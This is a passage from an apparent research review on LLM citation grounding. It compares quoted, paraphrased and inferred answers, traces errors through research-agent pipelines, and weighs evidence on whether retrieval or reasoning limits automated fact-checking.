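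One of the multi-step questions asks whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gives four quotations about the films and their directors but never answers the question. The entailed answer begins with "No" and explains that one director was Argentine and the other British. Among quoted answers to multi-step questions, about half of those rated below the top score for usefulness had this fault of giving the premises without the conclusion.

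Usefulness ratings rose as the answers moved further from their sources. When a quoted answer did not receive the top rating, the paraphrased version did in 65.4% of cases and the entailed version in 89.6%.

The citations became less complete at the same time. The table's second column gives the percentage of sentences that their citations didn't fully support. The third gives the percentage whose citations were relevant but supported only part of the sentence. This partial support is the main fault in Opus 5's answers.

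| Kind of answer | Without full support | Partly supported | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 9.7% | 2.5% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 11.3% | 6.6% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 14.8% | 9.9% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 23.8% | 12.3% | 1.75 |

Partial support was about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones. It is also harder to notice, because a reader has to open every citation and compare it with the sentence to find that something is unsupported. Most of the quoted sentences without full support had no citation at all, which is obvious at a glance. Paraphrasing the quotations also increased the time a person needed to check a sentence by more than 40%.

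About 85% of the sentences in GPT-4's entailed answers were fully supported, a much higher share than for Opus 5 in 2026. The gap doesn't mean that models have become worse at this, because the studies used different methods. The crowd workers who checked GPT-4's answers could read each quotation within its original passage of about 1,000 characters, which might supply a missing detail, while the judge in the clinical study saw only the quotation. GPT-4 also wrote its answers from quotations it had already selected.

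The two systems that added citations after writing did much worse. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a separate tool then looked for citations, which fully supported 43.4% of the sentences. The other was the version of Google Gemini publicly available in August and September 2024, which gave at most one citation per sentence and fully supported 15.0% of its sentences. Gemini 3.8 Flash fully supported 73.5% of its claims in the clinical study, but it was given the relevant sections and told to quote from them.

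Worledge and colleagues explain why adding citations afterwards is hard. Suppose the claim is that Z is X's maternal grandfather. According to one source, Y is X's mother, and according to another, Z is Y's father. Neither source is enough alone, so a system has to test combinations. Ten passages give 45 pairs, and 120 groups of three if pairs aren't enough.

They suggest splitting the claim into parts and finding a source for each one. This would work for the aspirin claim, because the dose and the starting date are both in the sentence. It is harder for the grandfather claim, which doesn't mention Y, and the third ferry claim, which doesn't mention the *Ulla*, because a system has to work out the missing link before it can look for evidence.

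A model can also choose its quotations first and write only what they support, as GPT-4 did in the 2024 experiment. Under the clinical prompt, models were instead to write each claim as a complete sentence and then attach a quotation. That order may have contributed to the missing evidence, although a model that plans its answer before writing could still select its quotations first. Neither study compared the two orders using the same model and sources.

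## Research agents: copied snippets and synthesised statements

In the clinical study, another model had selected the guideline sections, and the main fault was quotations that supported only part of a claim. A research agent has to find its own sources by searching the web. It then reads them and writes a long report with citations, usually by passing text through several language models in turn. Each model can introduce errors, but the chain lets researchers compare copied text with rewritten text within one system.

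### From search results to report

Most open research agents divide the work into three roles:

- A searcher sends queries to a search engine and shortens the pages that come back. It produces snippets, which are passages copied from a page, or summaries in new words.
- A researcher reads the searcher's output on one part of the question and writes notes with citations.
- An orchestrator hands out the tasks, collects the notes and assembles the final report.

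The orchestrator mostly sees the researchers' notes, not the web pages. If a searcher mistakenly wrote that the *Ulla* has room for 400 cars, the researcher and the orchestrator could both repeat this accurately and cite the right page, and the report would still be wrong. Comparing the report with the page would reveal the error but not where it started.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, checked each component's sentences against the text that component had received, to find where errors started. They ran three open agents (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each component. The LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, looked for passages in the component's input that together supported the sentence, and counted the sentence as a hallucination if they didn't support all of it. A supported sentence could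 still fail on its citations if it relied on unsourced input, had no citation, or lacked one of the citations it needed.

The test for snippets was simpler because each comes from one known page. The judge checked only whether the whole page supports the snippet, since taking a passage out of context can change its meaning. The table shows the percentage of sentences or snippets with a mistake.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
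|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The reporter is an extra component in MS-Agent that drafts the report chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it.

### One page or several

MS-Agent made one mistake in 110 reworded summaries and seven in 110 copied snippets. The difference could be due to chance, but rewording clearly did little harm there. This doesn't fit the explanation that AI-Q's results suggest on their own, which is that copying is safe and rewording is dangerous.

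AI-Q's searcher writes one summary of the top three search results for each query, while MS-Agent's summarises one page at a time. Combining documents may therefore matter more than rewording them.

A comparison within MS-Agent supports the same conclusion. Its single-page summaries come from GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the system. Its researcher, which uses the larger GPT-5 mini to write notes from several pages, made mistakes in 46.6% of its sentences. Hallucinations accounted for 92% of those mistakes, so the citation rules explain little of the difference.

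The systems also differ in other ways. AI-Q's summaries come from a commercial search service, Tavily, and Hirsch and colleagues don't identify the model behind it. The choice of model matters, since TrajectoryKit also summarises one page at a time but uses gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and had mistakes in 14.9% of its sentences. Even if Tavily's model were equally weak, 47 points of AI-Q's 62.0% would remain unexplained. The task may account for some of the rest, because Tavily's text answers a query, which could make a model more likely to add information from its training. MS-Agent's 0.9% may also understate the error rate of its summaries, because the system passes very short pages on unchanged instead of summarising them.

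The error criteria also differ, because a snippet can fail in only one way, while other sentences can fail because of their content or their citations. The paper's main text describes the snippet test as a check of meaning, but an appendix describes it as a check of exact wording. If the appendix is right, MS-Agent's 6.4% would be copying errors by GPT-5 nano, which picks out the excerpts.

The judge's labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences. But the annotators' instructions cover only sentences from final reports, so nobody seems to have checked the judge's labels for the searcher's summaries, where the 62.0% comes from. It is also unclear how many of the faulty sentences drew a conclusion that no page states. Some may only have mixed up details from different pages, which would not be a failure of inference.

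### Which errors reach the reader

A faulty note does no harm if the orchestrator never uses it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from the final reports. For each sentence that its citations didn't support, they tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had handled its input correctly, they moved to the component that supplied the input, and so on until they found a mistake or reached a web page.

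In AI-Q, this procedure attributed 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, although the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. For example, it accurately paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the link to the letter, so a reader couldn't check the statement.

The procedure probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It stops at the first faulty component it finds, so if a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the procedure counts only the orchestrator's mistake.

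Some errors pass through every later step unnoticed. In one case, the search tool generated a statement that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note correctly and kept the links. The researcher's and orchestrator's outputs would both pass a check against their inputs, but the reader receives a claim falsely attributed to several real articles.

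Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the copied snippets instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| | Sentences supported by their citations | Citations relevant to their sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
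| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Ratings of the reports' overall quality hardly changed. The first column has standard errors of three to four points, so gains of about five points are uncertain. If the gains are real, one sentence in the prompt helped about as much as replacing synthesised notes with copied text.

### Working links, unsupported facts

A reader who checks a citation quickly may see only that the link works and that the page is about the right subject. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably those two signs indicate that the page supports the claim. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each claim with its citation and checked whether the link opened. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

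Among the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant. The share of claims that passed the factual check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of its claims passed.

This gap resembles the difference between surface and inferential grounding, because relevance is easy to see from matching words. But the scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. A claim scored zero if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the judge uncertain. So the 52.3% of GPT-5.4's claims that failed are not all false, or even all clearly unsupported.

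Long pages may also have lowered the scores. For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the same limit applied to the factual check. If it did, any fact further down the page would have counted as unsupported.

Two further rules penalise ordinary ways of citing:

- When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software attaches it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover.
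- The judge considers each cited page separately, so a claim that needs two pages together, as the third ferry claim might, would fail twice.

The judge is hard to assess because Onweller and colleagues don't name the model behind it. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements to calibrate it, but don't report how often they agreed with it. The sample of reports may also be small. The questions came from a pool of 130, but every tested model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

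### More searching and information overload

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The table shows the percentage of claims that passed the factual check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
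| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 fell by 62 percentage points, from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22 points, from 80% to 58%. The paper gives the average drop as 42%, but it is 42 percentage points. More than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant at every setting.

The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. The more sources a model gathers, they argue, the harder it becomes to report each fact correctly and cite the right page for it. Claude's steady decline fits this explanation. GPT-5.4's decline is less regular. It lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, when there was still little to read, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150.

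The first row may also rest on very few claims. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many claims it covers, but 78.6% would fit 11 out of 14, and 80.0% would fit 4 out of 5, although larger samples could give the same percentages. A report based on two searches is also likely to be shorter and simpler. With more searches, a model can write more claims that combine sources. A judge reading one page at a time would reject those claims even if they were right. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading more from the effect of writing more claims of this kind.

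### Conclusions firmer than the evidence

A later study casts doubt on overload as a general explanation, though it measures a different fault. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for what they call smoothing, which is drawing conclusions that have some support in the cited documents but are stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify.

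In one example, a report claimed that using three techniques together would let very large models run without a sharp increase in delay. The sources showed that each technique can save resources in some settings, but no source tested all three together, and each technique adds its own overhead. A verifier that split the claim into parts could miss that the sources don't support the claim as a whole.

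The scoring method is designed to catch such cases. A model extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. For each conclusion, one model searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and another searches for exceptions, limits and contrary results. The system groups this evidence by topic so that findings on the same point appear side by side. GPT-5 then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Scores of 3 or more count as material smoothing.

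Seven systems answered questions from four collections. The table shows the results for the largest, which has 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 | Documents per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% | 19 |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% | 22 |
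| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% | 17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% | 39 |

These percentages may be too high. Two people scored 73 conclusions with the same guide, and the judge was within one point of the first annotator on 93% of them. But that annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored that high. The two annotators gave identical scores only 58% of the time, so part of the difference comes from how hard it is to say when a conclusion is too strong.

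If overload caused smoothing, reports with more sources should contain more smoothing. Systems that cite more documents do tend to smooth more, though this trend is mainly due to Gemini. But among reports by the same system, there was almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.03). The correlation was weakly positive for GPT-5.6 Sol and weakly negative for DR Tulu.

The agents also opened few of the pages they cited, only 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 2% for Claude Sonnet 5. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. An exact snippet can omit a limitation that appears later on the page, so copied text can pass the snippet test that Hirsch and colleagues used and still lead to an overstated conclusion.

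Singha Roy and colleagues then had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports from the full text of the cited documents, with web search turned off. In some versions of the prompt, they also told the models to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions with material smoothing across 61 questions.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
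| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The full documents contained far more text than the snippets, a median of about 155,000 words per report for Sonnet 5, yet smoothing fell, and by more than half when the models also had the instructions. At least for this fault, reading too little seems to be a bigger problem than reading too much. The result doesn't rule out overload in the earlier experiment, because here the models didn't have to search for or select the documents.

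### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that run their own experiments make a related mistake with numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The agents' working files were public, so the researchers could look for the source of each reported number.

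The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, of which 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211 numbers, 158 matched a recorded result for the quantity the paper described, and 53 were unsupported. Six of the unsupported numbers had no source in the files, while 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that such misattributed values make up 81% of unsupported numbers.

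One paper gave 0.9992 as the accuracy of its proposed method, but the files recorded that value for the baseline. Another took the figure 1.57 from a line that recorded how many seconds a step had taken. In both cases the number was copied correctly but used for the wrong thing, as if a report had taken "40 cars" from the ferry text and given it as the capacity of another ship.

Searching for the number usually doesn't catch this. When the researchers checked only whether a value appeared somewhere in the files, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. A verifier has to identify which experiment the sentence describes, then look up the value recorded for it.

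Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that approximates this without a language model. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to matching values in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it scores better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a number is untraceable. In the final test, most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable.

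Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. Given the passage and the three best-matching values from the files, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones (40%). This is a small sample from one benchmark, annotated by two members of the research team, who agreed closely on the 48 numbers they both annotated. Still, an exact match between numbers can apparently mislead even a recent, capable model that is given the relevant labels.

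### Conclusions about medical treatments

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, used expert medical reviews to test whether agents reach the right conclusion from many studies. The reviews came from Cochrane, whose experts collect the studies on a medical question, grade their quality and write an overall conclusion. The agents received the question, searched the web and wrote a one-paragraph conclusion.

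An agent could find the Cochrane review and copy its answer, so the researchers blocked the review and anything published after it. They tested the first group of systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. A model split each answer into atomic facts, and an LLM judge compared them with the review. Precision is *s* × (1 − *c*), where *s* is the share of an answer's facts that the review supports and *c* is the share it contradicts. Recall is the share of the experts' conclusions that the answer covers.

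The best system at the benchmark's release in June 2026, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an average F1 of 0.337 with the reviews blocked. It scored 0.508 with them unblocked, so part of its apparent skill at synthesis in that setting came from finding an existing synthesis. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 with the reviews blocked, but on a different set of 185 reviews. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so the scoring method allows high marks. The 0.95 isn't a human score on the same task, though, since writing a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

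An answer can include a true fact that the review leaves out, so low precision doesn't mean that most of the remaining facts are false. Contradictions are more serious. When the reviews were blocked, between 45% and 81% of the first group's answers contained at least one. This range partly reflects length. GPT-5.1, at the top, averaged 53 facts per answer, and only 4.5% of them contradicted the review. DR Tulu, at the bottom, averaged about 16.

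The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with two doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. The two gave the same label in 69% of cases when judging precision and 83% when judging recall, so even experts often differ on whether a review supports a medical statement.

Many of the errors seem to understate the uncertainty in the source. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, reduces cardiovascular disease more than usual diets do. But the Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low and considered the effect on major outcomes such as heart attacks inconclusive.

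Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of the agents' work to see where such errors started. In 18, the agents made errors of synthesis, such as treating very uncertain evidence as proof that a treatment works, or giving precise effect sizes that no retrieved source contained. The agents failed to find or choose the right studies in 6, so some logs had both kinds of failure. Finding better sources would not have prevented all these errors, because some agents overstated the evidence even after retrieving the Cochrane review itself.

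## The same verifier with different evidence

An agent that reaches a wrong conclusion may have misread good evidence or never found it. Several recent studies attribute these errors mainly to the search, arguing that language models reason well enough about a text but often receive the wrong one. This could also explain why inferred claims are harder to check than quotations. Searching for a quotation's words usually finds the passage it came from, while the facts behind an inferred claim may be in several places and share few words with it.

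*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) measured this problem on MuSiQue, the set of chained questions that InteGround also used. The retrieved text contained the necessary fact for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops, because a system can't search for the later facts in advance. Longer chains therefore tend to have worse evidence, and a low score on them could reflect a failure of either search or reasoning.

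### One model, three kinds of evidence

One way to separate the two is to keep the verifier fixed and change its evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, did this with Claude Opus 4.8. They used claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with abstracts of scientific papers. The model judged each claim three times with the same prompt:

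- with no evidence
- with passages retrieved by TF-IDF, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight
- with evidence that human annotators had selected.

The table shows the model's accuracy, with the number of correct verdicts in brackets.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% (51) | 69.1% (38) |
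| Retrieved | 38.1% (24) | 60.0% (33) |
| Human-selected | 87.3% (55) | 70.9% (39) |

On AVeriTeC, the model scored 49 points higher with human-selected evidence than with retrieved evidence. Usmanova and colleagues argue that reasoning ability can't explain this gap, because the model was the same in both cases, and conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck.

The evidence clearly caused the gap, but better evidence can also make the reasoning easier. AVeriTeC's annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from web sources, and the model received these questions and answers. For the fourth ferry claim, such evidence would give the ship's name, capacity and daily crossings as three separate answers, so the model would only have to multiply.

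### Why poor evidence can be worse than none

The model scored 43 points lower on AVeriTeC with retrieved passages than with no evidence. The passages were probably seldom enough to settle the claim. In the paper's wider tests, the top five TF-IDF results included only about 13% of the relevant evidence on AVeriTeC and 8% on ClimateCheck.

If the retrieved passages are irrelevant, a verifier that relies on them should answer "not enough information". But that answer is marked wrong, because the fact-checkers based their verdict on evidence the verifier wasn't given. Without any evidence, the same model could answer from memory and might be right.

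Some of Opus's 39 errors with retrieved evidence may therefore be sound judgements of bad passages. The accuracy figures don't show how many, but Usmanova and colleagues report that language models answer "not enough information" too often on informal and scientific claims. If Opus did this, it did the opposite of the InteGround models that accepted incomplete evidence and perhaps filled the gaps from memory.

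Related but incomplete passages can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a figure of 70% from a different part of the trial, and the system wrongly judged the claim refuted.

Retrieval sometimes improves scores. With a similar word-based search, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.0% to 52.6% on AVeriTeC, and the 70B version rose from 64.0% to 70.8%. On ClimateCheck, retrieval lowered their scores by 24 and 19 points. The 8B model's score couldn't fall as far on AVeriTeC because it was already so low without evidence. Both models may also have benefited from guessing "refuted", the label of nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims.

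### What 63 and 55 claims can show

The drop of 27 correct verdicts on AVeriTeC is far too large to be chance. The other differences are less certain. Human-selected evidence produced four more correct verdicts than no evidence on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck. Even if the evidence corrected four verdicts on AVeriTeC and made no correct ones wrong, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

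Wrong labels add more uncertainty. Two Claude models, including Opus 4.8 itself, reviewed 40 errors from across the study and attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat gaps under about five points as possible noise.

Limited reasoning may still explain some of the errors in the ClimateCheck result. Opus got 16 of the 55 claims wrong even with human-selected evidence, so a failed search can't explain those errors. If 38% of them were due to labels, about ten would remain, or 18% of the sample. In some of these, Opus may have failed to connect a slangy post with a formal abstract. In others, as the researchers also suggest, the abstract may not have contained enough information.

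Some AVeriTeC verdicts are difficult even with good evidence. With human-selected evidence, Opus reached 87.3% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 71.2, so it did worse on some of the rarer labels. Pavlíček and colleagues note that the dataset's original baseline almost never recognised conflicting evidence, even when given the annotated evidence. This may be partly because the conflicting-evidence label covers both disagreement between sources and claims that cherry-pick facts.

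### How much of the claim-only score is memory?

Opus scored 81.0% without evidence, but its knowledge may account for only about 20 points of that, because always answering "refuted" would score about 60% if the sample had the same mix of labels as the training data. For comparison, *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 53.2% on AVeriTeC without evidence.

Using newer claims wouldn't necessarily rule out memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could settle some claims published after their training ended, because the relevant facts were already public. Some of these claims required combining several known facts, which is inference even though the premises come from memory instead of a source. The claim-only score may therefore reflect remembered verdicts, remembered facts and reasoning about those facts.

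This weakens the comparison with human-selected evidence, because Opus may not have needed that evidence for some of its correct verdicts.

### Searches the model didn't request

Usmanova and colleagues also let Opus trigger a second search when the first passages weren't enough. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck.

The model searched for more evidence on only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 30 of the 63 right, so it must have got at least 17 of the other 47 wrong. It could have searched again for those claims too, though that might not have corrected every verdict.

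*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) makes the same distinction between missing evidence that no query would have returned and evidence that was available but the model never searched for. Only the first is purely a search problem. A model that never searches for the name of the Skarvik ship makes a reasoning error, even though an evaluation would record the error as missing evidence.

### Summaries that contained the verdict

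A larger study seems to give stronger support to the view that evidence is the main problem. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 macro-F1 from memory. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the score reached 0.90.

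DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. But according to their method section, every summary ended with the words "PolitiFact verdict:" and the rating. They also instructed GPT-3.5, which wrote the summaries, to focus on each article's main conclusion.

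The search placed the matching summary among the top three results for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%, so the answer was in the prompt for nearly every claim. A model only had to recognise which summary was about the claim and copy its rating. GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.90 is good evidence that it can do this, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether GPT-4o can work out a verdict from facts.

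The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, struggled even with this lookup, scoring 0.38 with three or six summaries and 0.44 with nine. When the search didn't return the matching summary, the models often gave a rating anyway instead of answering "not enough information".

The scores with web search have a similar problem. GPT-4o with search reached 0.76 without the summaries, and 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim.

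A fairer test would remove the verdicts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used a language model to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied a verdict from its fact-checking articles. The edited articles probably still make inference easier than the original sources would, because a fact-checker has already selected and combined the relevant facts.

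### Abstracts, full papers and selected passages

*DeepSciVerify* varied the amount of evidence for scientific claims. Each claim is a sentence in one paper that cites another, and the verifier must decide whether the cited paper supports or contradicts it. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 91 test claims. The first column excludes claims with insufficient evidence. In the last column, models could also use the full paper when the abstract didn't settle the claim.

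| Model | Abstract, two answers | Abstract, three answers | Full paper, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.9 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

Every model scored at least 9 points lower when "not enough information" was allowed as a third answer. Providing the full paper raised GPT-5.4's score by about 5 points and made little difference to the others. GPT-4's apparent drop from 82.2% to 81.3% may not be real, since those scores are consistent with 74 correct answers out of 90 and 74 out of 91.

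The best result, 86.7%, came from a system that used selected passages. GPT-5.4 read the abstract first. If it found too little information there, software chose the two parts of the full paper most similar to the claim, and GPT-4 read those. When GPT-5.4 chose the passages instead, with the same models reading them, the score was 83.3%. This suggests that how passages are chosen matters, but the difference is only about three claims.

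The labels may also understate the value of full papers, because the dataset pairs each claim with an abstract. If an abstract does not settle a claim but the full paper supports it, a verifier that correctly answers "supports" may be marked wrong.

The same study shows that models can give different verdicts on the same evidence. On 565 other claims, each paired with its abstract, GPT-5.4 identified 62% of the supported claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 81%. But Sonnet also accepted 34% of the claims whose abstracts gave insufficient evidence.

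*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also kept the evidence fixed, giving every verifier the same five sentences for each of 2,035 claims. Macro-F1 was 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.64 for Mistral 7B, and retrieval can't explain this 15-point spread. An NLI model that read the sentences separately scored 0.32, partly because the rule for combining its outputs ignored how many sentences it labelled neutral. The rule therefore rarely produced "not enough evidence", which was the right answer for half the claims.

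### Reasoning with and without the web

More reasoning can't supply facts that a model lacks. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with claims taken from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to posts on X. Models had to label 3,578 political and financial claims in five languages as true or false. The table shows their macro-F1 scores.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
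|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 58.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.7 | 61.2 | not tested |

Reasoning without evidence helped two models a great deal and slightly hurt the other three. Web search gave all three models that could use it their best scores, which shows that access to information matters for claims about recent events.

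The web results have the same weakness as the PolitiFact study, because a search may return a published fact-check instead of evidence to reason from. On Japanese political claims, for example, GPT-5-nano's sources included a fact-checking site. The experiment also didn't compare models' verdicts with and without reasoning on a fixed set of evidence, so it can't show how much reasoning helps once the evidence is available.

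Singh and colleagues also gave the models links that the volunteers had cited. This raised Grok's score by 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7. Better sources therefore added little to ordinary search, although Gemini seems to have made little use of the links.

### Fixed evidence, more steps

An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to give the verifier sufficient evidence every time and vary only the number of inference steps. Invented texts like the ferry example would prevent the verifier from answering from memory. Each text could come with claims that need one, two, three or four lookups, half of them supported and half with one link changed so that the text no longer supports them. The claims would also need to be similar in length and in word overlap with the text.

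Accuracy would stay level as the steps increased if missing evidence were the only problem, but fall if inference were also a problem. For example, a model that got each lookup right 95% of the time would complete 95% of one-step chains but only 81% of four-step chains. Adding irrelevant sentences to some of the texts would then show how much accuracy drops when the model also has to find the facts.

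*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, 2026) covers part of this design by varying where the necessary facts appeared among 18 documents. Accuracy fell to the level of the fact in the least visible position, which suggests the models had overlooked it. Reasoning models did as well with distracting documents as with the relevant ones alone, so distraction can't explain their remaining errors.

*RECON* (2026) tested question answering over long logs and compared accuracy with retrieved entries to accuracy with the complete evidence. Complete evidence raised accuracy by 59 to 64 points on three types of question, including those that required reconstructing a chain of events. But even with complete evidence, accuracy reached only 41.2% on questions about hypothetical changes and 33.3% on questions about time constraints. Whether errors come from missing evidence or from faulty reasoning may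 therefore depend on the kind of inference.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) comes closest to varying the number of steps. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents. For instance, whether a fund may buy more of a holding depends on the fund's current value and a clause in its investment rules. In one condition, the folder contained only the documents with the answer. The table shows accuracy in that condition by the number of lookups Sánchez assigned to each question.

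| Model | 2 lookups | 3 lookups | 4 lookups | 5 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 92.6% | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 96.3% | 90.2% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 96.3% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 100% | 96.3% | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 57.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 100% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 55.0% |

Accuracy fell by 14 to 45 points as the number of lookups rose from two to five. Adding irrelevant documents to the folder lowered the models' overall accuracy by 4 to 18 points. This suggests that longer chains of lookups are difficult even when the right documents are available.

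The evidence is still weak. Only seven questions had five lookups, so each one changes accuracy on that group by about 14 percentage points, and nobody checked that all five lookups were necessary. The models still had to find the relevant passages within the documents. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and Sánchez later judged two of the 41 questions defective. If questions with more lookups also had more complicated answers, grading errors could explain part of the decline.

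## Copying and chaining inside a transformer

In Sánchez's test, accuracy fell as questions needed more lookups, even when the folder held only the right documents. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, may explain this. A few specialised parts of a transformer can copy a sentence from its input, but in a chain of lookups each step depends on the result of the one before. If the computation has room for only a few steps in sequence, a verifier could recognise a quotation easily and still fail on a claim that takes several lookups.

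### Attention heads, layers and induction

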